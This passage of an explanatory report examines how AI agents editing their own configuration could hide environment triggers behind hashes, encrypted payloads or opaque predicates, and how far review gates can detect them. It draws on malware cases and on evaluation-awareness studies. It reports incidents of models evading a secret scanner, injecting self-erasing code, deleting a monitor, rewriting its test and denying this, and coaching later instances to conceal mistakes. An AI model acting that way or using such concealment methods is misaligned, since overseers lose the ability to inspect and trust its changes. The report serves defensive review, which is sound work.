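# Hidden environment triggers in AI-proposed configuration changes: hashes, encrypted payloads, opaque predicates and the limits of inspection

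## What is a hidden trigger, and why would a gate have to look for one?

A hidden trigger is a condition in a program that is true only in a particular place or at a particular time, together with behaviour that depends on it, written to hide the condition or the behaviour from anyone reading the program. Security researchers know hidden triggers from copy protection and from malicious software, which uses them to avoid showing harmful behaviour on an analyst's machine. They matter for artificial intelligence because some AI agents, language models that act through software tools over many steps, now propose changes to the software that runs them. Somebody has to decide whether to accept those changes, based on what testing and reading can reveal.

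### The agent, the gate and the proposal

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, called the harness. The agent's configuration includes prompts, tool settings, scripts, dependencies (libraries by other people that the scripts use) and sometimes model components, such as a small file of additional weights. Several current systems let the agent edit much of this. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent whose editable repository holds its task loop, tools, prompts, memory handling and even its review logic, while a launcher and a supervisor are kept separate. When the agent completes one improvement, it can schedule the next, so proposals keep arriving. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) covers SICA, an agent that revises the program directing its own model calls, and HyperAgents, a system in which even the procedure for producing future changes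 can be changed.

The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed configuration before it takes effect. The reviewer is the person, program or AI model that inspects the proposal for the gate. The reviewer inspects the configuration diff, which is the exact list of lines, files or parameters that the proposal would change. Gates differ a lot. *Ouroboros* sends every change to the core code through a reviewed commit, an entry in a version-control system that leaves an auditable record. The gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) relies on replay. The agent writes a new rule for its own behaviour, and the surrounding software scores a recorded session again with the rule in force. The software keeps the rule only if it repairs the fault without making another measure worse. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a fuller procedure,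 with trial runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment), a fixed set of regression tests, a written rationale for each change and human review of the risky ones.

A reviewer cannot rely on the stated purpose of a change to know what the change does. In an experiment in *Small but Mighty* (2026), where nobody was trying to hide anything, GPT-5.4 revised eight modules of a small coding agent, each time under an instruction from a fixed list. The researchers classed each instruction by what it asked for, and counted a revision only after people had verified that it did that. One instruction asked for type hints, which are annotations that normally have no effect on a running program, plus a small change to a conversion or a default value. A diff of that kind is nearly all cosmetic, and the line that alters behaviour sits among lines that do not.

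### A trigger in plain view

The following toy configuration sets how much detail a program writes to its log.

```
if host_name is "prod-01":
    logging_level = "warning"
otherwise:
    logging_level = "debug"
```

The program records only problems on the machine called prod-01 and nearly everything elsewhere. Engineers write lines like these for good reasons, since a full log on a busy production server is expensive and may capture customers' data. The lines are still a trigger in the sense used here, which is an environment check (a test of some observed value that reveals where or when the program runs) together with the behaviour it switches on.

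The trigger has three parts. The observed value is the host name, which the program gets from the operating system. The comparison tests whether that name equals "prod-01". The payload is the behaviour that runs only when the test succeeds, here the quieter log. In this version, a reviewer can read all three parts in a few seconds.

An author could conceal three things about a trigger. The first is the value being checked for. If the program compares hashes, a reviewer can see that it checks the host name but not which name would match. The second is what the program does when it finds that value. Encrypting the payload hides this by leaving only a block of unreadable data in its place. The third is whether the branch matters at all. An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the author knows in advance but an analyst finds hard to work out, so a reviewer cannot easily tell live code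 from dead code.

Triggers with harmful payloads can cause trouble without any of this. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack that the company's red team, its in-house attackers, developed against OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A compromised library checks for an environment variable that marks a Codex session. If the variable is there, the library writes a new instruction file for the agent, with instructions to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the delay out of its summaries. The observed value is the variable and the payload is the instruction file. People designed this trigger, and the check was in a dependency, where a reviewer who reads only the agent's own scripts would miss it.

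### Why testing is not enough

Dynamic testing means running the proposed configuration and watching what it does. Suppose the gate runs the logging example on a machine called test-07. Every run will produce detailed logs, because repeating the test does not change the host name. That result is accurate for test-07, but only a run under the name prod-01 would show the different behavior. A tester would try that name only if something in the diff suggested it or if the tester, who usually knows the production environment, thought to imitate it.

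Replay tests have a similar weakness because they run a change only on the cases that somebody chose to keep. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* therefore treats the choice of protected cases as a main factor in what its gate can detect.

If a configuration contains a language model, the model can also check its environment by recognizing that its surroundings look like a test, and no line in the diff would show that check. Current models are fairly good at this when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could identify the source of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five closed questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript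 scores higher than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

The style of the model that produced each transcript accounted for about 11% of the variance in the judges' scores, and Li and colleagues applied a correction for it. A more important limitation is that they measured what models can do when asked. They did not measure whether a model raises the question unprompted or acts differently once it has an answer.

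There is reasonably clear evidence that models raise the possibility of being tested without being prompted. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models on a safety test with the same models in similar real cases from Codex logs. In their written reasoning, the models stated that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

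It is less clear how models behave when they suspect a test. In that study, which tested whether models respect warnings, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Infobae reports the explanation that the models were guessing at the test's purpose. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The study covered only six models, and its test cases matched the real cases only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concludes that evaluation awareness can make a test overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour, but adds that models which scored better in the test still tended to do better in production.

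Other results are mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line to say that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it dropped only from 57% to 53%. The author spent a couple of days on one environment and calls the result very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. The results may differ partly because the researchers used different models, since two successive versions of Fable responded so differently.

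Anthropic's own audits suggest that the influence of test awareness is at least common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that an automated judge used readouts of the model's internal state to connect test awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, the system card gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

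The direction of the effect matters less for a gate, because the sandbox is a poor forecast of production whether the model behaves better or worse in it. The measurements also bear less directly on written triggers, because an agent that can tell a test from real use could, in principle, use what it knows to write an environment check. Improving the tests helps for a time, but OpenAI expects that an environment one generation of models found realistic will look artificial to the next.

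### What reading adds, and the terms it requires

Static inspection means judging a proposal by reading or analysing it without running it. Its great advantage is that it can be done from any machine. A reviewer who reads the logging example on test-07 learns what it would do on prod-01 and every other machine. An automated search of the diff for "host_name" would work nearly as well. Concealment takes this advantage away, and explaining how far requires a few terms from cryptography.

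A hash is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from data. It is easy to compute, but the only feasible way to recover the original data from it is to guess inputs and hash each guess. Websites check passwords by storing only the hash of each password, hashing whatever a visitor types, and comparing the two. An employee who opens the file of stored hashes sees strings of characters that do not resemble the passwords. Similarly, if a proposal contained the hash of "prod-01" instead of the name, the reviewer would see a string that does not resemble the name.

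An encryption key is the value that turns unreadable data back into readable data. In a toy cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet, "debug" becomes "ghexj", and the key is the number three. Real ciphers have far too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. A program that decrypts data usually carries its key or fetches it from a known store, where a reviewer can look for it. But a program with an environment-derived key computes it from an observed value, such as the host name, so the key appears nowhere in the diff.

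Both devices are only as strong as the value behind them is hard to guess, and min-entropy measures this. It is a number of bits, calculated from the probability of the single likeliest value:

H = −log₂(p_max)

If a host name is equally likely to be any of 1,024 names, each has probability 1/1,024 and the min-entropy is 10 bits. If one of the names instead has probability one half, the min-entropy falls to 1 bit, however many names share the other half, because someone who tries the most likely name first succeeds half the time. A randomly chosen 128-bit key has 128 bits of min-entropy, and nobody will guess it. Min-entropy depends on what the guesser knows as well as on the value itself, so a host name that a stranger would struggle to guess may be obvious to the people who run the machine.

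### Whether an AI agent has done this

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an AI agent proposing a hashed, encrypted or opaque trigger in its own configuration. This is weak reassurance, because such a trigger would be designed to be hard to notice, and the companies that run the most capable agents do not publish everything they observe. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* notes that OpenAI has been releasing such disclosures less often than it would like. However, there are documented cases that are similar in some respects.

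OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the case closest in technique to a hidden trigger. An internal model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token in its code. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and had the program reassemble the token at runtime, so that the complete string never appeared in the code. The model was deliberately hiding the token from static inspection, but the code did not check its environment or change the model's own configuration, and the model said openly, in its comments to the user as well as in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner.

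TechRadar describes another case, in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos lacked permission to edit certain files. The model injected code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges, and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. It said it wanted to keep the file diffs clean. Anthropic lists the episode in the model's system card among instances of covering up wrongdoing. A reviewer who saw only the final state of the files would have missed the change, though again nothing in the account suggests a hashed or encrypted condition. Anthropic says it substantially reduced such problems before release.

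Agents have also weakened their own oversight in readable code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes how an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, asked to copy part of a serving system from a reference version, removed the monitor that watches for misbehaviour. It also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent, and when the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it denied it. A gate that relied on the repository's own tests would have passed this change, but a reviewer who read the diff could have caught it. According to Engadget, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added plain-text instructions during its training for its later instances on how to conceal mistakes from testers.

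AI agents have disguised a string to hide it from a scanner, altered the checks that applied to them, and misreported what they had changed. They can also often tell a test from real use. No published case shows an agent combining these behaviors into a concealed trigger. Knowledge of how triggers can be concealed comes from human-written software and cryptographic theory.

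## How do hashes and encryption hide what a check looks for and what it does?

### Storing a hash in place of the name

An author who wants to hide which machine the logging example singles out can store the hash of "prod-01" in place of the name.

```
if hash(host_name) is "7c41e9":
    logging_level = "warning"
otherwise:
    logging_level = "debug"
```

The value 7c41e9 is made up and far too short, since SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. The program still works as it did before, because only the hash of "prod-01" matches the stored value.

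In 2008 Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, in *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation*, wrote this step in a general form. Let X be the value that the program observes and c the constant that makes the test succeed. The author replaces the test

X = c

with the test

Hash(X) = H_c, where H_c = Hash(c).

The author computes H_c once, stores it in the program and leaves c out. This relies on two properties of cryptographic hash functions. The hiding depends only on preimage resistance, which means nobody can feasibly work back from H_c to c. Second-preimage resistance keeps the program correct, because nobody can feasibly find a different value with the same hash as c, so in practice the new test succeeds exactly when the old one did.

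A reviewer can still see that the condition tests a hash of the host name, and can read both logging levels. Only c is hidden, so the reviewer knows that some machine will log less than the others, but not which one. That may not matter much. If the branch switched the log off, a sensible reviewer would reject the change without needing to know the name. Sharif and colleagues note that hashing alone does not stop static analysis, because an analyst can read the behaviour without solving the condition.

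Hashing is a bigger obstacle for tools that try to work out which input leads to a branch. Such a tool treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions on the way to the branch and solves them like equations. It can solve X = "prod-01" at once, but hash functions are designed to make Hash(X) = H_c infeasible to solve.

A hash in a configuration diff is not suspicious in itself. Dependency lists often include a hash of each library so that the installer can detect a damaged or altered copy. A reviewer can check such a hash by downloading the library, hashing it and comparing the results, because each hash is listed with its library. In the logging example, the reviewer sees a hash but isn't told what the author hashed. The reviewer can still easily test a guess, such as "prod-01", by hashing it and comparing the result with the hash in the diff.

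### Encrypting the payload under the same value

The author can hide the payload too, by encrypting it under a key computed from c and leaving the key out of the program.

```
if hash(host_name) is "7c41e9":
    apply decrypt("Xq0vT2mZ...", key made from host_name)
otherwise:
    logging_level = "debug"
```

On prod-01 the test succeeds, and the program makes the key from the host name it has just read. It decrypts the block, gets the line that sets the logging level to "warning" and applies it. In symbols, the author stores the payload B only in encrypted form, as Encr(B, c). The program computes Decr(Encr(B, c), X), which equals B when X equals c. On any other machine X has a different value and decryption produces gibberish, so forcing the program into the branch on test-07 does not reveal the payload.

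The key must differ from the stored hash, and an author could easily get this wrong. A cipher needs a key of fixed length, host names vary in length, and hashing the name is the obvious way to get a fixed length. But Hash(c) is H_c, which stands in plain sight in the comparison. A reviewer could copy it from there, use it as the key and read the payload without ever learning the host name. Sharif and colleagues point out this flaw and avoid it by hashing the observed value together with a nonce, an arbitrary extra value N:

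key = Hash(X | N)

In Hash(c | N), the bar means that the program joins c and N before hashing them. N is visible in the program, but nobody can compute the hash without c. As a first check, a reviewer can quickly try the stored hash as the key.

After this step the reviewer can see that the program reads the host name, hashes it and makes a key from it. The length of the encrypted block gives a rough idea of the payload's size, and the surrounding code shows that the program will use the result as configuration. The reviewer cannot see the payload or which host name the check looks for. Both depend on c, so anyone who guesses c can recover both.

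### Cheeba and the clueless agents

Virus writers used the idea before researchers studied it. Cheeba, a computer virus of the early 1990s, searched infected machines for one particular file before it launched part of its code. In *Foundations and Applications for Secure Triggers*, Futoransky, Kargieman and colleagues give the file's name as USERS.BBS and say that the virus hashed each of the computer's files and compared the result with a stored value. Sharif and colleagues say that it hashed the files' names. Their version fits better with the antivirus company Kaspersky's entry on a DOS virus that contains the text "CHEEBA" and is probably the same virus or a close relative. Kaspersky describes that virus as harmless and says that part of its code stays encrypted until someone opens a certain file, whose name is the key. If the accounts concern the same virus, Cheeba combined a hashed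 comparison with an environment-derived key.

In 1998 Riordan and Schneier's *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* gave the method a name and a more respectable purpose. Its agents were mobile agents, programs that move from computer to computer doing errands for their owner, and had nothing to do with language models. Whoever runs a computer that the agent visits can read all of its code, which may reveal the owner's plans. The paper proposed agents that carry encrypted instructions and make the key from something they find on the way. It called such an agent clueless because its purpose cannot be read from its code until it has made the key.

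They assumed a reader who can inspect the whole program, supplies all of its inputs and can give it false information about its surroundings. They offered four basic constructions against such a reader. In the table, N is the observed value, H is a hash function, M is a value stored in the agent, R₁ and R₂ are nonces, and K is the key.

| Test | Key if the test succeeds |
|---|---|
| H(N) = M | K = N |
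| H(H(N)) = M | K = H(N) |
| H(Nᵢ) = Mᵢ for several observations | K = H(N₁, ..., Nᵢ) |
| H(N) = M | K = H(R₁, N) ⊕ R₂ |

In all four constructions, knowing the stored value M does not reveal the key K. The double hash shows this most clearly. Hashing N gives K, and hashing K gives M. Someone reading the program has only M and would have to invert the hash function to find K. The construction with several observations needs all of them to produce a key. In the last row, ⊕ means exclusive or, which combines two strings bit by bit, and R₂ lets the programmer choose the key in advance.

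In their patent search example, Alice has thought of a smoke detector with a snooze alarm. She wants to search a patent database for it without revealing the idea to the database's owner. Her agent carries a nonce, a hash of the phrase "smoke detector with snooze alarm" combined with the nonce, and an encrypted instruction to report to her. The agent combines each five-word sequence in the database with the nonce, hashes the result and compares it with the stored hash. If they match, the agent hashes the sequence without the nonce to get the key and decrypts the instruction. The database's owner can watch all this but will learn Alice's idea only if the database already describes it in those words.

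Riordan and Schneier saw that the method would work equally well for attackers. They describe a virus carrying instructions for a single company's network, encrypted using the name of a machine on that network. This works like the host-name example, but with a more harmful payload. They also suggest that defenders could use the method to build an intrusion detection system whose rules an intruder could not read in advance.

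Riordan and Schneier see the dictionary attack, in which the reader tries likely values one after another, as the weak point. Dates are easy to guess this way because there are so few of them. Their time-based constructions therefore depend on an outside server that helps to make the key only after, or only before, a set moment. A reviewer would see the program contacting that server. Riordan and Schneier also concede that someone who has both the agent and the environment that activates it has all of its secrets.

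The French computer virus researcher Éric Filiol took the method further in 2005 with the Bradley virus, a research design whose strongly encrypted code takes its key from the environment. A year later, *Anti-Disassembly using Cryptographic Hash Functions*, by Aycock, deGraaf and Jacobson, described a variant without an encrypted block. Their program joins the user name to a stored value, hashes the result and runs a few bytes of the hash as machine code. The program's author chooses the stored value so that the right user name produces the intended bytes. This works only for tiny payloads. The researchers' trials produced five bytes, enough for one jump instruction to another part of the program, and they estimated that producing eight would probably require a special-purpose machine.

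Aycock and colleagues note that an analyst of such a program can see the stored value, the position of the bytes within the hash and the kind of value that serves as the key, and can be expected to know the hash function. The analyst lacks the key and the resulting instruction. The researchers still expected ordinary antivirus methods to recognise such a virus, since "Precise detection does not require full understanding." A gate can likewise decide whether to accept a change without decoding every part of it.

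### Two questions that an inspector cannot answer

Futoransky and colleagues at Core Security Technologies formalized the idea in 2006. They define a trigger as an algorithm that holds a secret and returns it only if its input satisfies a hidden condition. This is narrower than the sense used so far, which includes even the plain logging example. They call a trigger secure if a reader cannot feasibly learn anything about the secret's content, even with the trigger's code, the list of conditions its author might have chosen and the probability of each.

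One of their examples is a worm that a government releases before a war. It steals passwords and spreads like many other worms, but it also carries an encrypted module for certain targets. The attacked country's security team can read all of the worm's code and still cannot answer "What is the worm looking for?" or "What does the worm do after finding it?"

The obvious way to build such a trigger is to store H(b), the hash of the right value b, next to the secret encrypted under b. In a footnote, Futoransky and colleagues warn that standard cryptographic assumptions, such as H being one-way, do not automatically make this secure. A one-way function guarantees only that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. Its output could still include half of b, provided the other half was hard enough to find. The usual security proofs for encryption assume that an attacker has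 no such hint about the key, so the hash and the encryption can each meet their own security definition while the combination leaks information. Nobody expects a well-designed modern hash function to leak in this way, so the warning concerns what theorists can prove and does not give a reviewer a practical way to recover the secret.

Their own constructions come with proofs. In one, the author stretches b into a longer string with a pseudorandom generator, a function that turns a short random string into a long one that looks random. The program stores the beginning of the long string for the test, and the author encrypts the secret with the rest. The stored part gives no usable information about the rest, so it doesn't reveal the key. Another construction uses no separate hash function and tests the observed value by using it as the key to encrypt a block of zeros. A reviewer who searches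 a diff only for calls to hash functions would miss that version, though the encryption is still visible.

The proofs assume that the author draws b at random from all strings of a given length, so its min-entropy equals its length in bits. Host names are not random, because people choose them to be memorable and number them in sequence. The theorems therefore have little bearing on a trigger that depends on a host name. Futoransky and colleagues describe their treatment of how authors pick conditions as introductory and say that applications will need much caution.

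Their subsequence trigger goes beyond comparing one value with another. It takes a long input and tests only certain bits of it, without revealing which. Suppose a program collected the host name, the user name, the disk size and a dozen other facts about the machine and passed them all to such a test. The reviewer would see all the inputs but not which ones affected the result, although they would have reason to ask why a program needs so much information to set a logging level.

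Secure triggers have two limits that help a gate. They prevent analysis of the hidden code before it runs but not afterwards, because the program has by then decrypted it. Whoever controls the machine can also block the code without being able to read it.

How much an analyst can learn also depends on access to the environment the program targets. In *Environmental Authentication in Malware*, Blackthorne, Kaiser and colleagues (2017) model the contest between analyst and program in three settings. In the blind setting, the analyst has no access to the target environment. In the basic setting, the analyst can load one set of analysis tools onto an affected machine. In the resettable setting, the analyst can make several copies of the infected environment. They work out exactly when the program's secret can stay hidden in the blind and basic settings, and show that in the resettable setting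 the analyst can always win under mild conditions.

This is encouraging for a company that reviews changes to its own agent, since it usually runs the production machines and can copy them. An outside researcher who finds the same program on the internet is often in the blind setting. But a copy contains only what existed when it was made, so if the program is waiting for a message that will arrive next month, even a perfect copy of today's machine lacks the value that activates it.

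### An experiment on seven malicious programs

Until 2008, an author who wanted an environment-derived key had to design the program around it by hand. To help defenders prepare, Sharif and colleagues set out to show that a tool could add such a key to existing malware automatically. Their tool reads a program's source code and finds conditions that compare an input with a fixed value, along with the code that runs only when each condition holds. It then replaces each comparison with a comparison of hashes, encrypts the dependent code and removes the key.

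They targeted what they call an input-oblivious analyser, meaning any tool or person with no information about the program's inputs apart from the program itself. Some reviewers know more than that. An engineer who knows the names of the company's servers, for example, has the kind of information they assumed the analyser lacks.

They tested the tool on seven malicious Linux programs, counting two components of the Slapper worm separately. They identified 92 triggers by hand, then checked whether the tool had concealed all of the code behind each one. They graded the protection as strong if the condition used text, medium if it used whole numbers and weak if it used yes-or-no flags.

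| Program | Triggers | Strong | Medium | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slapper worm, network component | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Slapper worm, backdoor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BotNET, a remote-controlled bot | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered passwd program | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered login program | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered top program | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Altered chsh program | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
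| Total | 92 | 59 | 28 | 2 | 3 |

Sharif and colleagues count the strong and medium cases as successes, which gives 87 of 92. They treat weak protection as a failure, since a flag has only two possible values. (Their text mentions only two triggers in the chsh program where their table has four, but this hardly changes the result.)

The figure of 87 measures how much existing malware the tool could convert, not how long the code would have stayed hidden, because nobody in the experiment tried to guess the values. The grades don't measure this well either, since they depend on the type of data and not on how predictable a particular value is. One condition graded as strong compares a password with "satori", an ordinary Japanese word that a list of common words could well contain. The 28 medium cases depend on whole numbers of limited size, and Sharif and colleagues themselves say that checking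 all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers may not be a formidable task. The sample is also lopsided, because 80 of the 92 triggers come from BotNET and one component of Slapper. Both programs wait for commands from outside, and the method works best on fixed commands.

### Conditions that do not fit

The method works only when the condition tests whether the observed value equals one fixed value. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a program that acts only between the 11th and the 19th of the month. Hashing does not preserve the order of numbers, so the hash of 12 need not lie between the hashes of 11 and 19, and comparing hashes cannot show whether a day is in the range. Nine different days also satisfy the condition, so no single value can serve as the key. An author could test for each of the nine days separately and encrypt a copy of the payload for each. The reviewer would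 then find nine hashes and nine blocks of the same size, and would need to try only 31 days to open them. For a large range, writing out every value may be impossible.

Conditions of the form "anything except" are more important for a gate. To behave well in the sandbox and differently everywhere else, an agent might use the condition "the host name is not test-07". The author can hash that comparison so that the reviewer will not see "test-07". But every other host name satisfies the condition, so there is no single value to make a key from, and the payload has to stay readable. To encrypt the payload in this way, the author must know an exact value that the program will read where the payload is supposed to run. The third trigger in the altered login program failed for a related reason, since it used "not equal" and depended on a counter that other parts of the program changed.

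The method also requires an exact match. A capital letter or an extra space in the host name produces a different hash, and the payload never runs. Riordan and Schneier faced the same problem with the patent search, where a database entry might describe Alice's smoke detector in slightly different words.

A value can be hashed this way only if it is fixed when the author prepares the program. The altered version of `top` hides certain running programs from the user, but it reads their names from separate files, so the tool had no constant to hash. A reviewer of a similar configuration could find the names by opening those files, if they thought to look outside the diff.

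Sometimes a program also needs the same code in more than one place. If a condition has the form "the host name is prod-01 or the day is after the 11th", the date test needs a readable copy of the payload. Encrypting the copy behind the host name then does not hide the payload's behaviour, because an analyst can read the other copy. Sharif and colleagues note that the analyst still cannot prove that the two copies match.

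### SUNBURST

The best-known use of hashed checks in a real attack was in SUNBURST, a backdoor that the security company FireEye disclosed and named in December 2020. Attackers had hidden it in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program, which many large organisations use. After installation, the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then checked its environment before contacting the attackers.

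Several of these checks used hashes. The backdoor hashed the name of the process it was running in to confirm that it was inside Orion. It hashed the names of the machine's other processes, services and drivers and compared the results with stored lists of hashes, which turned out to be those of antivirus programs and analysts' tools. It also hashed the name of the Windows domain, the group of computers the machine belonged to. Some of the stored hashes were of SolarWinds' internal domains, so the backdoor stayed inactive on the networks of the company that was unknowingly distributing it.

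Defenders recovered most of the names by guessing. The attackers had used a variant of FNV-1a, a simple, fast hash function not designed for secrecy, and anyone could copy it from the code. FireEye published the stored hashes, and analysts ran long lists of known program names through the function and shared the matches. Good candidates were easy to find because security companies' product names are public.

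SUNBURST used hashes only for comparisons and did not encrypt its main functions with a key derived from a value it observed, so analysts could read what the backdoor did while they were still working out which names it avoided. Most of its checks accepted any value that was not on a list, so they could not provide a key. The backdoor also searched domain names for the words "test" and "solarwinds". Hashes could not hide these words, because finding a word inside a longer name requires a pattern. SUNBURST compressed and encoded the patterns instead, which anyone can undo without a key.

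The SolarWinds case is weak evidence about whether a reviewer would have noticed the hashes, because the attackers inserted the backdoor during the company's build process and the source code its developers could review did not contain it. But the case does show that someone who knows the likely values can quickly work out what a hashed check looks for. Guessing also opened the encrypted payload in event-stream, a JavaScript package that an attacker had tampered with in 2018, but it failed against the main encrypted payload of Gauss, spyware that researchers discovered in 2012.

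## Can a reviewer recover the hidden value by guessing?

### The cost of a search

A reviewer who wants to guess a hidden host name needs a list of candidates and a way to test each one. The diff supplies the test, which is to hash a candidate and compare the result with the stored hash. Sharif and colleagues give the time needed to try every candidate as a product:

search time = |D| × τ

Here |D| is the number of values that the program might observe, and τ is the time needed to test one. If the reviewer knows only that the value is n bits long, |D| is 2ⁿ. On average the search ends halfway through the list, or earlier if the reviewer tests the most likely candidates first.

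The table assumes 10 billion tests a second. The bits are the min-entropy when every candidate is equally likely.

| Candidates | Number | Bits | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32-bit integers | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 32 | 0.43 seconds |
| Ten lower-case letters | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 47 | 3.9 hours |
| Ten letters of either case or digits | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 60 | 2.7 years |
| A random 128-bit value | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | 10²¹ years |

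One graphics card can reach this rate. *[Benchmark] GeForce RTX 5090*, a published test of the password-guessing program hashcat, records 197.4 billion hashes a second with MD5, an old and fast hash function. SHA-256 takes roughly seven times as long on such hardware, so the card can still compute well over 10 billion hashes a second. The same card, made for video games, outperformed two much more expensive AI processors in tests by researchers at Specops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*.

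A thousand cards would finish the third row in about a day, but a billion would still need about 10¹² years for the random value.

The other factor, τ, depends on the hash function. Some functions, such as bcrypt, are deliberately slow, to protect stored passwords. *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025) reports about 9,900 bcrypt guesses a second on each of two RTX 5090 cards at a common setting. At that rate, one card would need five days to try every 32-bit integer and about 450 years to try every string of ten lower-case letters, but only half a second to try a list of 5,000 host names. A slow hash therefore helps to hide a value only if it is already fairly hard to guess, and does little for one on a short list.

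### What a salt changes

A salt is an extra value, usually random, that a program joins to the data before hashing it. Without one, somebody could hash every common host name once, keep the results in a table and look up any stored hash almost instantly. A salt makes that table useless because "prod-01" has a different hash under every salt, so a reviewer has to run a separate search for each condition that uses a different salt.

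A salt does not change the number of guesses in each search. The program needs the salt to run, so a reviewer can copy it from the diff and combine it with each candidate. With 5,000 possible host names, the reviewer still computes only 5,000 hashes. Screening a thousand diffs, each with its own salt, against all those names would require 5 million hashes, which takes less than a millisecond at the assumed rate.

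An author might also apply a private function to the value before hashing it. Sharif and colleagues note that this does not fundamentally enlarge the search. The reviewer has to extract the function from the program and apply it to each candidate, which takes some skill and makes each test a little slower.

### Drawing up the list

The number of values a reviewer must try depends on what the program reads, and the reviewer can often find that out. Sharif and colleagues suggest tracing the tested variable back to its source. If it comes from the system clock, the reviewer needs to try only valid dates and times. If it is the result code of a request to the operating system, there may be only a few possible values.

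*Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation*, by Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, estimates how many values several common inputs can take. Combining about 6.3 million American surnames with 4,250 first names gives roughly 2³⁵ user names, though real user names can also contain abbreviations and digits. There are 2³² IPv4 addresses and about 2²⁵ seconds in a year. At 10 billion tests a second, the longest of these searches takes about three seconds.

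If the program combines a user name, an address and a time into one key, their possible values multiply to 2⁹² combinations, and searching them would take about 16 billion years. Asghar and colleagues point out a drawback for the program's author, which is that the payload will then run in fewer places.

Real attackers have used many kinds of value. *Execution Guardrails*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, mentions network shares, physical devices, software versions, files, system time and addresses. Several of the malicious programs it lists use the serial number that Windows gives to a disk volume. That number has only 32 bits, so if it were the only value used, a reviewer could find it by guessing in less than half a second.

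Sometimes a reviewer can guess the payload instead. Ebowla, a framework for encrypting programs under environment values, stores a hash of the payload rather than a hash of the key. It decrypts first and then checks whether the result has the right hash. Asghar and colleagues show that a detector with a collection of known programs can hash each of them and recognise the payload without finding the key. Ebowla's developers suggest leaving the last few bytes out of the hash, but the program has to contain the number of bytes omitted, so the detector can omit the same number. In the logging example, a stored hash of the payload would be very weak protection, because a program has perhaps five logging levels and the reviewer could hash the line for each.

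A reviewer can check guesses without a stored hash if they can recognise a correct decryption, because only the right key produces a readable setting or a working program.

### The reviewer's advantage

Most of the research on these methods is about an analyst who finds a suspicious program without knowing its intended target, and so has to consider every computer in the world. MITRE ATT&CK describes the method as hard to block, partly because attackers do not make their keys from a standard set of attributes.

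A gate is usually in a much better position, because its company runs the production machines and has, or can collect, records of their names, user accounts, addresses and installed software. The reviewer can therefore run the check on every value that production would supply and see whether any matches.

Asghar and colleagues express the difficulty of the search as p, the probability that a randomly chosen machine has the values the program checks for. An analyst who keeps picking machines at random will need about 1/p attempts on average. If the target is one machine among the world's billions, that means billions of attempts. If it is one of a company's 5,000 machines, p is 1/5,000 for the company's own reviewer, who can try all of them.

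Riordan and Schneier concede that anyone with both the program and its activating environment can learn everything. One of their constructions relies on an outsider lacking that environment. To defeat dictionary attacks, they suggest making the key from three host names found behind a company's firewall. Once inside, the program can collect the local names and try every combination, while an outsider would have to try combinations of all the host names in the world.

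Suppose that the company has 5,000 names. The number of ordered combinations, allowing repeats, is

5,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹¹

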